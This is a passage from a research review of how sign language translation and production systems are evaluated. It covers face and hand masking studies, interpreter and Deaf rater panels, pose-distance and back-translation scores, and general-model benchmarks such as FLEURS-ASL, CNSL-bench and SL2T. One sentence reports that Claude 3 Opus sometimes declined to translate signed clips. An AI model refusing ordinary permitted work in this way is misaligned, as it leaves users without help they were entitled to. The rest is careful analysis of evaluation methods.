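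In one of their examples, the reference is "It is dark, I am afraid." The system wrote "Night is very quiet" without the added face input and matched the reference exactly with it. The signer's frightened expression may have helped with "afraid", but the rest of the sentence improved too, so the example doesn't isolate the face's contribution.

Tu and Weng also tested whether the system puts question marks in the right places, using the 116 CSL-Daily sentences that contain one. They removed all the words and compared only the sequences of punctuation marks. Adding the face raised the score from 64.94 to 68.63 out of 100. But every reference contains a question, so a system that became more inclined to write question marks would improve without reading the face. ASL-MTP avoids this problem by testing in both directions. Scoring the other 1,060 CSL-Daily sentences in the same way would show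 how often the system turns a statement into a question.

Using an emotion network also risks confusing grammar with emotion. Raised brows occur both in surprise and in yes-no questions, and furrowed brows occur both in anger and in questions with a question word. Tu and Weng expected the network to transfer because of this overlap, but signers can also be surprised while making a statement or angry while asking a yes-no question. *Emotion Recognition in Signers* (2025) points out that grammatical and emotional expressions often occur at the same time and that a system has to separate them. FEA-SLT has no step that does this.

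Some researchers examine a system's internal workings instead of its output. In *Cross-Attention Based Influence Model for Manual and Nonmanual Sign Language Analysis*, Chaudhary and colleagues built a translation system that processes the face and the rest of the upper body separately, then examined its attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes at each step. The weights on the face were higher in some examples, such as an enthusiastic "Christmas is my favorite season!" But adding the face raised BLEU by only 0.05 points in the comparison on the forecasts, so high attention to the face evidently doesn't mean that the face improves the translation.

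### Face and hands in different studies

The ASL model relies on the hands, but several systems trained on the German forecasts lose more BLEU from masking the face than from masking the hands. The studies use different scores, which could explain the disagreement, but both also scored complete translations. Ranum and colleagues asked questions about the translations' content, and Karabüklü and colleagues used BLEURT. The table shows how much of its normal score a system keeps after masking. The ranges cover six systems for the German and Chinese data, and the eleven groups of sentences for the ASL model.

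| Hidden | German forecasts, question score | CSL-Daily, question score | ASL model, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 64–80% | 4–16% | 38–67% |
| Face | 62–70% | 40–68% | 92–102% |

BLEURT doesn't fall to zero for a useless translation. For the ASL model it stops falling at about 0.25, and hiding the face as well as the hands lowers it little further. Hiding the hands alone therefore destroys most of what the translations convey. The difference from the German results is not only due to how the studies scored them.

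The kind of system can't be the whole explanation, because when the hands are hidden, the output of the same six designs loses most of its content on CSL-Daily but keeps most of it on the forecasts. Ranum and colleagues suspect the cause is the forecasts' narrow subject matter, which makes the sentences easy to guess. This could explain why the hands matter so little there, but not why hiding the face hurts results as much as hiding the hands.

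Mouthing could explain it. The interpreters in the forecasts translate live and sometimes follow German word order, so they may also mouth many of the German words. A system could then learn to lip-read part of the forecast. Evidence from British television makes this plausible. In *BSL-1K* (2020), a network that saw only the signer's face identified 42 percent of the signs correctly. But *BSL-1K* found its clips by searching for mouthed words, so the mouth was unusually informative. *Toward American Sign Language Processing in the Real World* (2023) also gives ASL examples in which a system translated a mouthed word correctly only after it received mouthing features.

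The evidence from the forecasts is mixed. A version of Wu and colleagues' system that translated from the lips alone scored 12.73 BLEU, about half the score of the full system. But the translations they print are poor. For a forecast of changeable weather on Monday and Tuesday, the system gave the forecast for Wednesday the ninth of July. For twelve degrees by the North Sea and four in the Eifel hills, it gave sixteen in the Vogtland and fourteen on the Upper Rhine, which has the right form but the wrong temperatures and places. Much of the score may come from having learned how forecasts are usually worded. The lip-reading network was trained on people speaking, though, so a system trained directly on the interpreters might get more from their mouths.

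The face also identifies the signer, and because the same interpreters appear in the forecasts' training and test sets, a system may have learned which phrases go with which person. Hiding the face would remove that clue along with the grammar and mouthing. The ASL model was trained on far more people, so recognizing any one of them would have helped it less. This is conjecture, because none of these studies measured how well a system recognizes the interpreters.

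Some of the gap may come from the masks. The outline masks that Ranum and colleagues used can leave the handshape recognizable, but an outline of the face shows almost nothing about the eyebrows or lips. Even with rectangular masks, though, the hands mattered much less on the forecasts than on CSL-Daily.

The two findings are compatible if both kinds of system read the mouth to some extent and neither makes much use of the eyebrows. Hiding the mouth and the brows separately in the German forecasts, as Karabüklü and colleagues did for ASL, would test this. If nearly all the loss came from the mouth, the systems would probably be reading mouthed German. If the loss were spread over the whole face, the systems would more likely be recognizing the interpreter, and the loss should shrink when the test set contains only interpreters absent from the training data.

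## Human judges and the scoring of signed output

Masking the face can show whether a system uses it, but not whether the system translates well. The most direct way to judge translation quality is to ask people who understand the signing. In 2022 and 2023, teams in the yearly WMT translation competition translated Swiss German Sign Language into German, and interpreters scored the results.

### Interpreters with a slider

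Müller, Ebling and colleagues (2022), in *Findings of the First WMT Shared Task on Sign Language Translation*, hired four trained interpreters whose first language was German. Each interpreter watched up to ten consecutive news clips, with one system's translation beside each clip, and scored every translation on a slider from 0 to 100, with marks from 0 to 6 as guides. The organisers left grammar out of the instructions so that raters would concentrate on meaning, and they mixed human translations in with the systems' output. Müller, Alikhani and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the Second WMT Shared Task on Sign Language Translation*, repeated this with three interpreters. Half of the test sentences came from the news and half from examples in an online sign dictionary.

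| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation, average score | 87.1 | 83.8 |
| Best system | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Agreement between raters (κ) | not reported | 0.80 |
| Raters' agreement with their own earlier scores (κ) | 0.76–0.90 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Average time for 100 sentences | 45 minutes | 29 minutes |

Kappa (κ) corrects for scores that match by luck:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

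A is the share of scores that match, and C is the share that would match by chance. The organisers divided the slider into seven steps before counting matches. If two raters chose the same step for 80 percent of the sentences and would match on 50 percent by chance, κ would be 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

A κ of 0.80 is high, but these raters had an easy job, since nearly every sentence was either a human translation or close to nonsense. The 2022 organisers acknowledge that few scores fall in the middle of the range. Interpreters might agree less about translations that are only partly correct.

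The system scores are now out of date. The organisers supplied 35 hours of video in 2022 and about 437 in 2023, while Google has since trained a system on 100,000 hours. The best-rated machine translation of 2023, with a score of 99, was the greeting that opens the Swiss evening news, which a system can memorise.

In 2023, people who had watched the signing gave the human translations an average score of 98.6 on the dictionary sentences but only 68.8 on the news. The organisers suggest that hurried interpreting, badly cut clips and missing context caused the low news scores. BLEU treats these same German translations, including the news ones, as the correct answers.

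The 2022 ratings also allow a rare comparison of automatic scores with those of people who saw the video. Across the seven systems, the correlation with the interpreters' scores was 0.51 for BLEU and 0.31 for BLEURT, whereas BLEURT usually correlates better in written translation. With only seven systems, either figure could be due to chance. The few sentences that systems got right were also short stock phrases such as "until next week", which favour BLEU because it counts exact matches.

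### Distance between body points

Both competitions invited systems that translate into sign languages, and the organisers were ready to have people rate the results, but nobody entered one. The organisers offered no automatic score because they knew of none that worked.

Researchers who build such systems use automatic scores anyway. Many of the systems produce a pose sequence, which gives the positions of points such as the fingertips, elbows and lips in every frame. Other software can turn this into an animated figure. The simplest score compares the generated poses with those of a person signing the same sentence:

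1. A program finds the same points in the video of the person.
2. It moves and scales both bodies so that the shoulders line up.
3. It calculates the distance between each frame i of the output and each frame j of the reference, d(i, j) = (1/K) Σ ‖pₖ(i) − qₖ(j)‖, where pₖ and qₖ are the positions of point k and K is the number of points.
4. It pairs up the frames, in order, so that the total distance is as small as possible. This step, called dynamic time warping, allows for people signing at different speeds.

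If the reference hand rises through heights 0, 1 and 2, and the generated hand goes through 0, 0, 1 and 2, a frame-by-frame comparison would count the late start as an error. Time warping pairs the first reference frame with the output's first two frames, so the distance is zero.

The score counts any difference from the reference as an error, even when the signing is correct. A left-handed signer would get a poor score for a perfect sentence, and so would a signer who placed the mother on the right and the father on the left when the reference has them the other way round. But signing QUEEN instead of KING would barely affect the score, because only a few finger points move.

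Small technical choices also change the result. *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* (Jiang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 versions of the distance score. It tested each version by using clips of single ASL signs to search for other clips of the same sign among four times as many clips of different signs. A random order would give an average precision of about 20 percent. A widely used version reached 27 percent, and the best reached 55 percent. The versions differed in which points they used, whether they trimmed idle frames and how they handled frames where hand tracking failed. Those that used only the hands did best, so a score tuned in this way would not detect a missing eyebrow raise.

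### Translating the signing back into text

In *Progressive Transformers for End-to-End Sign Language Production* (2020), Saunders, Camgöz and Bowden proposed scoring generated signing by back-translation. They trained a translation system on poses from the German weather forecasts, ran it on the generated signing, and compared the resulting German with the original sentence using BLEU. The method allows for different ways of signing a sentence, provided the back-translator can translate them.

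The back-translator is the weak point because it may fill in the rest of the forecast when only part of the generated signing is clear, which inflates the production system's score.

A weak back-translator also gives low scores to good signing. *SignRR* (2026), which presents a sign language production system that retrieves and refines real motion, reports that its back-translator scored only 5.06 BLEU-4 on human signing from CSL-Daily. Generated signing can hardly score much higher, so differences between systems are limited to about five points.

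In *Continuous 3D Multi-Channel Sign Language Production* (2021), Saunders and colleagues found that their generated poses could get better back-translation scores than human ones. They attribute this to the poses extracted from real video being jerky, while theirs were smoother. This is plausible, but it means that outscoring human signing on back-translation isn't evidence of better signing.

Back-translation can also hide grammatical errors. *SiLVERScore* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that should sign "Mary gave John a book" but moves GIVE in the wrong direction, so that John gives the book to Mary. If the back-translator ignores the direction and writes the more likely sentence, "Mary gave John a book", the output gets a perfect BLEU score.

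When a back-translation scores low, developers can't tell whether the signing system or the back-translator made the mistake. *SignGPT* (2026) describes a system that answers questions in ASL. A language model judged back-translations of its answers and found 52.2 percent of them relevant, but the paper cautions that this figure mixes the system's errors with the back-translator's. As a check, *Semantic Residual Vector Quantization for Sign Language Generation* (2026) used a second back-translator, and both ranked the new system above an older one. But two back-translators trained on the same weather forecasts may make the same guesses.

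To avoid some of the guessing, Jiang and colleagues suggest calculating the probability that the back-translator assigns to the original text, given the signing, instead of having it write a sentence. Correct translations are then no longer penalized for being worded differently from the original. Common sentences get a high probability whatever the signing shows, but this cancels out when two systems are compared on the same sentence.

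### Matching the signing with its meaning

SiLVERScore skips the step of writing a translation. It uses CiCo, a network that learned to give a video and its sentence similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content. The calculation has four steps:

1. The network divides the video into overlapping windows and computes an embedding for each.
2. Google Translate turns the German or Chinese sentence into English, and the network computes an embedding for each word.
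3. The program measures the similarity between every window and every word.
4. For each window, it gives more weight to the words that match best and adds up the results. It then averages over the windows and rescales the score to a range of 0 to 100.

For example, if a window has similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 with two words, the weights are about 0.65 and 0.35, and the window scores 0.59. The scoring uses no reference video, so a left-handed signer doesn't lose points merely for looking different from one.

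Imai and colleagues tested whether the score can distinguish the right sentence for a video from a random one. The right pair scored higher with probability 0.99 on both the weather forecasts and CSL-Daily. On the forecasts, back-translation reached 0.95 with BLEURT and 0.72 with BLEU-4. But a random sentence usually differs from the right one in nearly every detail, and counting shared characters also reached 0.99 on CSL-Daily. Although the paper opens with the example of a swapped giver and receiver, none of its three main experiments tests such a swap.

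Another experiment compared sentences that the interpreters signed with varying intensity, which can show how strong the rain is. BLEU-4 fell as intensity rose (a correlation of −0.20), while SiLVERScore stayed level. That is useful, because vivid signing shouldn't lose points. The experiment doesn't show that SiLVERScore would fall if a system left the intensity out, and Imai and colleagues make no such claim.

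Embedding scores also transfer badly to new datasets. SignCLIP, a similar network trained on many sign languages, put the right clip first for only 0.14 percent of the signs in ASL Citizen, and for 6.4 percent after further training on that collection. Imai and colleagues conclude that, for now, each dataset needs its own version of the score, so a community without a dataset can't have one.

### Thirteen Deaf raters

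To find out which of these scores agree with Deaf people's judgments, Jiang and colleagues hired 13 native deaf signers, seven for Swiss German Sign Language, four for Italian Sign Language and two for French Sign Language. They rated 2,650 examples using the slider from the WMT competitions, giving 11,471 ratings. The sentences came from the Swiss sign dictionary.

The raters saw moving skeletons from four sources. The first was human signing reduced to keypoints. The second was sign.mt, which looks up each word in a dictionary of signs, joins the results, and fingerspells any word it can't find. The raters found the amount of fingerspelling frustrating, so the researchers made a second version of sign.mt that leaves those words out, which was the third source. The fourth was Sockeye, a neural network trained to produce poses directly.

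| Source | Deaf raters (0–100) | Standard point distance (lower is better) | Tuned point distance (lower is better) | Embedding similarity | Back-translation, BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human signing | 76.6 | – | – | – | 15.1 |
| sign.mt, second version | 30.1 | 20.7 | 4,509 | 89.9 | 6.9 |
| sign.mt, first version | 22.0 | 25.4 | 5,172 | 81.6 | 3.5 |
| Sockeye | 5.1 | 17.0 | 11,880 | 94.5 | 3.4 |

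Six of the 14 automatic scores in the study, including the standard point distance and the embedding similarity, rank Sockeye first, although the raters gave it 5 points out of 100. Sockeye's training rewarded output that stayed close to real poses on average, so it probably learned to keep the hands in typical positions without forming recognisable signs.

A second table gives the rank correlation between each score and the average human rating. The columns for a single system show whether a score ranks that system's better sentences above its worse ones.

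| Score | Within sign.mt, second version | Within Sockeye | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard point distance | 0.33 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Tuned point distance | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Embedding similarity between poses | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.10 |
| Back-translation, BLEU-4 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.21 |
| Back-translation, BLEURT | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Back-translation, probability of the text | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
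| Another human rater | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

Across all examples, the tuned distance agrees with the raters almost as well as they agree with one another. Most of that agreement comes from separating Sockeye from the dictionary systems. Within a single system its correlations are low, so it would be a poor guide for a developer trying to improve one system. The probability that a back-translator assigns to the original text is the most consistent score, and Jiang and colleagues recommend it wherever a suitable back-translator exists. They had one of the strongest available, trained on a large collection of online signing. In their review of production research, few teams had released the back-translators used for their published scores.

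The raters agreed with one another much less than the WMT interpreters had, with a κ of 0.36 against 0.80. Their agreement with their own earlier scores was only 0.49. Jiang and colleagues suspect that raters lack a clear definition of good signing. Inexperience is a weaker explanation, because the 2022 interpreters had never rated machine translations either, yet were far more consistent. Some of the gap probably comes from the material. The interpreters mostly saw either good translations or nonsense, whereas sign.mt's skeletons averaged 22 to 30 points, a range where judgments are harder.

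Human signing averaged only 76.6, while human translations of sentences from the same dictionary scored 98.6 in the other direction. The skeleton format may account for much of this gap, since it removes facial detail and adds tracking errors. If so, the ratings partly measure the format, and a system's score should be compared with 76.6 rather than 100.

### Scoring the grammar separately

In *BackTranslation2.0*, Cory, Ivashechkin and colleagues (2026) try to check the signing piece by piece. Tools extract information about the signs, the use of space, the handshapes and movements, the smoothness of the motion and the picture quality. Language models then compare these findings with one another and with what the sentence should look like in British Sign Language. One comparison covers the direction of verbs, which addresses the problem of the swapped giver and receiver, and another covers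 the face and head.

Fixed formulas turn the results into four scores:

- Grammatical correctness covers word order, pointing and the direction of verbs.
- Phonological accuracy covers handshape, movement, location, orientation and the face.
- Motion fluency covers how natural and smooth the movement is.
- Generation fidelity covers whether the body looks realistic.

Native Deaf raters scored a set of BSL videos on the same four criteria, following a protocol that linguists and deaf experts developed together. Cory and colleagues report that their score correlates strongly with these ratings on all four, in a comparison with six existing scores. Their score is the most promising of the automatic methods because a developer can see what went wrong. The evidence so far covers one language and comes from the team that designed the score. Using it for another sign language would require tools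 that recognise that language's signs and grammar, and most sign languages have far less recorded video than BSL for building such tools.

### Who judges, and on what

The WMT interpreters were a reasonable choice for translation into German, since they read German as a first language and understand the signing. For signed output, the 2022 organisers prefer Deaf raters, because the sign language is usually a second language for hearing interpreters. The organisers also suggest showing raters a reference in sign language instead of the written sentence, so that Deaf people can judge without relying on German.

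Production studies vary widely in what their judges score. For *RoboSTAR* (2026), a system that generates signing for humanoid robots, four fluent signers gave each of 15 sentences a single score from 1 to 10, covering meaning, handshape, naturalness and timing. A smooth but meaningless sentence could therefore get the same score as a correct but jerky one. The questionnaire for *SignFLIP* (2026) instead has separate 1-to-5 scales for meaning, smoothness, anatomy and clarity of the hands.

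Systems can rank differently on separate scales. In *Diverse Signer Avatars with Manual and Non-Manual Feature Modelling* (2025), five BSL interpreters rated six sequences. Of the two older systems, PENet scored higher on accuracy (3.57 against 2.43) and AnimateAnyone on visual realism (2.33 against 1.73). The researchers also found that the visual preferences of people who don't sign didn't match accuracy. Raters gave SignGPT 4.35 out of 5 for smoothness and 3.67 for the appropriateness of its answers.

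The 2025 review *Co-creation for Sign Language Processing and Machine Translation* lists several older translation systems whose developers evaluated only the translation software, without any Deaf participants.

*Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Venade, 2025) sets out a 15-point ethical framework from the European Union of the Deaf, which represents national Deaf associations. It was published with funding from the sign language company Signly. The framework calls for Deaf communities to take part throughout development, for data from native signers that includes regional and minority variants, and for fairness tests that consider disability, language, ethnicity and gender together. It holds developers responsible for linguistic and cultural appropriateness as well as technical performance.

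The framework has no rating scale or pass mark, so benchmark makers would have to turn it into a procedure. At a minimum, Deaf signers would help choose the criteria as well as score the output. Raters would come from more than one region, and reports would give results for each variety and the average. Otherwise, a sign that is normal in one city and unfamiliar in another would look like an error or a disagreement between raters.

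### The cost of asking people

Human ratings cost less than one might expect. Jiang and colleagues' raters scored about 100 examples an hour and were paid roughly 40 dollars an hour, so all 11,471 ratings would cost about 4,600 dollars. Having three people rate 500 sentences from one new system would take 15 hours and cost 600 dollars. Recruiting, instructions in sign language and software would add to these costs.

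Raters are hard to find because the same community must also supply the corpus signers, annotators and translators. Jiang and colleagues had only two raters for French Sign Language, too few to tell whether an unusual score reflects the sentence or the rater. In a very small community, raters may recognise the person in the reference video, which makes it hard to score impartially.

A small panel can also produce scores that tell us little. Two signers rated 300 pairs of glosses and sentences for *IsharaBART* (2026), a translation system for Bangla Sign Language, and gave an average score of 99.2 out of 100. The pairs may be excellent or the raters may have been generous, and adding some deliberately wrong pairs would show which. Jiang and colleagues included human signing and repeated items in their study for similar checks.

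Raters are scarce, so it helps to share their ratings. The two WMT competitions and Jiang and colleagues published theirs, so anyone with a new automatic score can compare it with existing human judgments before recruiting more raters. For a language without any ratings, a few hundred rated examples from several different systems would be more useful than thousands from one, because a score that looks accurate on one kind of system can fail badly on another.

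## General AI benchmarks and the place of signing in them

Sign language researchers and developers of general translation and language models have separate benchmarks. The general ones are often multilingual suites, which contain the same test items in many languages. Once a language is in a suite, it gets a score whenever someone evaluates a new model on the whole suite. FLORES, a widely used translation suite, had no sign language until 2024.

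### How a suite adds a spoken language

FLORES consists of 3,001 sentences from 842 short English Wikipedia articles, and translators have put the sentences into more than 200 languages. *FLEURS* (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022) added about 12 hours of recorded speech in each of 102 languages. Three paid native speakers read each sentence aloud and paid evaluators checked the recordings, according to *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024). *The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues) added multiple-choice questions about FLORES passages in 122 language variants.

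Nearly every step in adding a language requires writing or sound.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A translator writes each sentence in the new language | A script |
| The translator corrects mistakes by editing the text | A script |
| Native speakers read the sentences aloud | People who can read the language, and audio |
| A program compares a system's transcript with the sentence | An agreed spelling |
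| A program compares a system's translation with the sentence | A written reference |
| Translators write the comprehension questions and answers | A script |

Because the later steps reuse the written translation, each new test takes less work than the one before. *2M-BELEBELE* (Costa-jussà, Yu and colleagues, 2025) turned the comprehension questions into a listening test in 91 spoken languages. A program matched about 80 percent of the passages to existing FLEURS recordings, so the team only had to record the rest, along with the questions and answers.

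Computer-generated speech would be cheaper still. An earlier version of the paper, Costa-jussà, Yu and colleagues' *2M-BELEBELE* (2024), tested whether it could replace human recordings by running three speech recognition systems on the FLEURS recordings and on a synthetic copy. In 10 of 22 languages, including French and Spanish, the three systems ranked in a different order on the synthetic copy. Generated signing would probably be a worse substitute, since Deaf raters gave dictionary-based generated signing only 22 to 30 points out of 100.

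### How ASL entered FLORES

ASL has no written form that signers could read from, so Tanzer needed people who could translate the English and perform it on camera. He recruited five Certified Deaf Interpreters, who are Deaf or hard-of-hearing signers with native or near-native fluency and a professional qualification. Suitable interpreters were hard to find because much of their usual work is turning a hearing interpreter's ASL into more natural ASL, and not all have experience with English text. For each interpreter he chose, several other candidates withdrew or suited the material less well.

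The interpreters spent an estimated five to six hours preparing each hour of video, partly because FLORES articles are short and each has a new subject. The videos contain 7.49 hours of signing, which implies roughly 37 to 45 hours of preparation. To correct a mistake, an interpreter had to film the whole article again and risk making new mistakes. Tanzer, a proficient but non-native signer, checked all the videos and, because time was short, requested new takes mainly from the two fastest interpreters.

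The interpreters also had to specify details in ASL that English leaves open. An English sentence can mention a crash without naming a vehicle, but a signer who shows the crash with a classifier has to choose a handshape for a car, a plane or something else. The interpreters chose the most likely option and used it throughout the article, so the signing can contain details that the English reference lacks.

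Other information disappears in the signing. For a sentence that begins with "he", the interpreters pointed, as if the viewer already knew the person. One reference says that "he" worked on television shows in the 1980s, but the signed clip doesn't indicate the person's gender. The Deaf signer who translated the clip back into English wrote "they", and a system trained on YouTube videos wrote "she".

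FLEURS-ASL avoids several weaknesses of older benchmarks. Tanzer made it separately from any training corpus, so unless a model trained on FLEURS-ASL itself, its training data won't include these videos, though it may include other online videos of the same interpreters. The content is much narrower than everyday signing. It has no dialogue, is mostly in the third person, and lacks topics specific to Deaf life. All five interpreters signed in professional recording conditions.

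### One Deaf translator, forty sentences

For the human baseline, a native Deaf signer with professional experience in sign language education translated 40 sentences back into English, eight from each interpreter. The table shows the scores.

| Interpreter | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68.5 | 16.1 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 21.7 |
| 0 | 63.4 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 63.1 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 60.6 | 9.0 |
| All | 64.6 | 13.0 |

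Interpreters 1 and 2 restructure the English most freely, and the translator got the lowest BLEU scores on their clips. BLEURT scores vary much less between interpreters. The differences between interpreters were much larger in the How2Sign human baseline, and Tanzer attributes the more even results here to stricter recruitment.

The translator also made real mistakes. An interpreter's "6,500" looked like "2,500" because two fingers lined up from the camera's angle. The Iranian revolution became the Iraqi revolution, and the Argentine Theatre became a guitar theater. In one sentence, the translator wrote that American troops were going to Syria when they were leaving, and corrected this after seeing the whole article. The baseline therefore measures how one competent person did on 40 isolated clips, some of them ambiguous, and is not an upper limit on how well people can translate ASL.

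### General models in 2024

Tanzer gave the same 40 clips to three general models of the time.

| Translator | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf signer | 64.6 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 32.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.6 | 0.2 |

He concluded that the models had virtually no understanding of ASL, and their output supports this. For the sentence about television shows, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote "I am learning sign language." For one about new ways to study the brain, it wrote "You must think! Use your brain!", probably because the signer pointed to the head. Claude 3 Opus sometimes declined to translate.

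The models received only one frame per second. A typical clip in the benchmark lasts about 13 seconds, so a model saw around 13 still images for a full English sentence. Signing in BSL clips has been measured at nearly two signs a second, and at that pace many signs would not have appeared in any frame. The experiment shows that users who uploaded signing to these models got useless translations, but it does not show how much better the models might have done with every frame.

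Sentences unrelated to the signing still scored 20 to 32 points on BLEURT, so the gap between no understanding and the Deaf translator is about 32 points, roughly half the translator's score of 64.6.

Tanzer wanted developers to make FLEURS-ASL a standard part of their evaluations of new models. He had seen users declare several times that a model understood signing when its translation was wrong or could be guessed from the context.

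### ASL questions in 2M-Belebele

Meta's 2M-Belebele includes ASL videos of 2,000 sentences in 488 passages, with 900 questions that have four possible answers each. Multiple choice suits signing well because it doesn't matter how a system would phrase its translation, and a Deaf person could answer the same questions for comparison.

The recordings are less suitable. Two interpreters each signed half of the material, so a result for one half depends on one person's signing. They also translated and filmed one sentence at a time. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the use of space across sentences, because the signer has to name a person again each time instead of pointing back. A four-sentence passage signed continuously could have tested this use of space.

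Costa-jussà and colleagues do not give a comparable ASL score. They report that the openly available translation model they tried did no better than chance, which is 25 percent with four answer choices. For spoken languages, they combined a speech recognition system with a language model.

| Correct answers (%) | Written passage | Spoken passage |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.8 | 95.7 |
| Average of 59 languages | 87.5 | 79.4 |

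With speech, the system loses almost no points in English but about eight on average, and some of the largest losses are in Burmese, Maltese and Assamese.

### Naming signs in Chinese National Sign Language

In 2026, two university groups tested more recent general models on single signs, a much easier task than translating sentences. *CNSL-bench* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,707 signs from China's official sign language dictionary, each presented as a Chinese description of the movement, a drawing and a video. The model picks the sign's meaning from four options, with the three wrong ones chosen at random.

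The table shows some of the 21 models. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct had the best video score of the open models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Correct answers (%) | Description | Drawing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6 | 67.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 61.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 67.1 | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| Random choice | 25.2 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| People | 96.9 | 97.4 | 97.4 |

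If GPT-5 either knew a sign or guessed at random, a score of 56.7 percent would mean it knew about 42 percent of the signs, since (56.7 − 25) / 75 = 0.42. This estimate is rough because a model can also rule out one or two options without knowing the sign.

GPT-5 scored 33 points higher on descriptions than on videos, partly because a description can give away the meaning. The description of LAPTOP mentions striking keys, so anyone who reads Chinese could guess the answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the video of the same sign, it described a hand resting on a "foundation" and chose "because". A benchmark suite that tested sign languages only through written descriptions would greatly overestimate how well models understand signing.

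Letting the models reason for longer did not solve the problem. GPT-5 scored 53.1 percent on videos at its low reasoning setting, 56.7 at medium and 54.0 at high. Increasing the frame rate from two to ten frames per second raised GPT-5's score by 3.3 points but did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The human score comes from a professor of sign language linguistics and three students, one of them hearing-impaired, who had each studied signing for at least a year. They scored 97 percent, which shows how easy the questions are for someone who knows the standard vocabulary. Deaf people who use regional signs might do worse, since Zhao and colleagues left out regional variants to avoid ambiguity. They also note that the benchmark doesn't cover free translation.

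### Naming ASL signs without options

In *Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Javorek, Honzík and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They showed models 668 clips from WLASL300, a collection of 300 ASL signs, and asked for the English gloss of each without giving any options. The test was zero-shot, meaning that none of the models had special training for the task.

| Model | Correct (%) |
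|---|---|
| Best open model (Qwen3-VL-30B) | 1.35 |
| GPT-5 | 15.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with all 300 glosses listed | 32.28 |
| Specialised classifier trained on these signs | 89.97 |

The classifier can only answer with one of the 300 glosses, so the fairest comparison is with the 32.28 percent that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored when given the full list. Different names for the same sign explain little of the remaining gap, because accepting synonyms from a dictionary added less than two points to Gemini's score.

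When given a list of glosses, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B tended to choose from the top. It answered ABOUT, the first word in the alphabetical list, for 457 of the 668 clips. When the researchers reversed the list, its most common answers were YOUR and YOU, which were then at the top.

Javorek and colleagues also ran a simpler test, asking the models whether a clip showed a given sign. Half of the clips did, so guessing would be right half the time. Given only the name of the sign, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73 percent of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 55 percent. With a description of the movement from an ASL dictionary, these figures rose to 80 and 68 percent. Qwen could evidently match some movements to a description, even though it didn't know the signs.

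The paper reports that Gemini performs slightly worse when the prompt includes the description, as measured by F1 score, which ignores correct "no" answers. Without the description, Gemini answered yes to 71 percent of the clips, so it found nearly all the matching signs but also accepted almost half of the wrong ones. Accuracy, which counts correct answers of both kinds, rises by more than six points with the description.

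Some of the proprietary models' success may come from having seen the test clips in training. WLASL's clips come from online videos, and the companies don't disclose their training data, so Javorek and colleagues could not determine whether this had happened. Testing the models on newly filmed clips of the same 300 signs would settle the question.

The best general model also depends on the test. GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points on the Chinese videos but lost to it by nine on the ASL clips. The two tests differ in language, answer format and number of frames, so either result alone is poor evidence about sign language in general.

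GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and their successors may do better. The later Gemini 3 Flash answered only 7.4 percent of Testa and colleagues' questions about German forecasts, a test on which a translation with no information scores close to zero. But Flash models are built for speed, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest models. A developer could check in a day whether a new model does better by running FLEURS-ASL or either of the 2026 tests on it before release.

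### SL2T

The large advance of 2026 came from a specialised system, SL2T. According to Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* (2026), it trained on more than 100,000 hours of data in over 50 sign languages. About a quarter is ASL, roughly 25 times as much as YouTube-ASL contains. A program on the phone locates points on the signer's body and sends only their coordinates to a server, where SL2T turns them directly into text. In Google DeepMind's experiments, training on many sign languages together gave better results than training on one.

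The first release of Gboard's sign language interpreter translates ASL into English, for dictation and for replies in live conversations. It launched on the Pixel 11 in August. On 1 December, Schenck (2026) reported in *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter* that it was coming to select Motorola, Samsung and other Pixel phones. ASL is still the only sign language he names.

Google DeepMind reports a zero-shot score of 70 BLEURT on the sd-test part of FLEURS-ASL. Tanzer, who is also on the SL2T team, had drawn the 40 sentences for the human baseline from the same part.

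| Translator | BLEURT on FLEURS-ASL |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 32.2 |
| Tanzer's model, 2024 | 37.2 |
| The same model after extra training on the test's interpreters | 42.2 |
| Deaf translator, 40 sentences | 64.6 |
| SL2T, 2026 | 70 |

The progress since 2024 is real, since differences in wording or sentence selection could not produce a gain of more than 30 points. The sample translations that Google DeepMind published also keep most of the content. For example, the translation of a passage about the Cook Islands gives the right number of islands and both of their names, which the interpreter probably had to fingerspell.

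### Above the human baseline

SL2T's lead of 5.4 points over the Deaf translator is much weaker evidence. The human score covers only 40 sentences, and its average ranged from 60.6 for one interpreter's clips to 68.5 for another's. Comparing SL2T with the translator on the same 40 sentences would remove the effect of which sentences were sampled, but the comparison would still include only one translator.

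Better English also raises scores. When Yazdani and colleagues had a language model polish translations of the German forecasts without seeing the video, BLEURT rose by about one to five points. The Deaf translator was told not to agonise over the task and wrote quickly, and some of the sentences are awkward. SL2T's are fluent, so much of its lead could have come from better English rather than more accurate translation of the signing.

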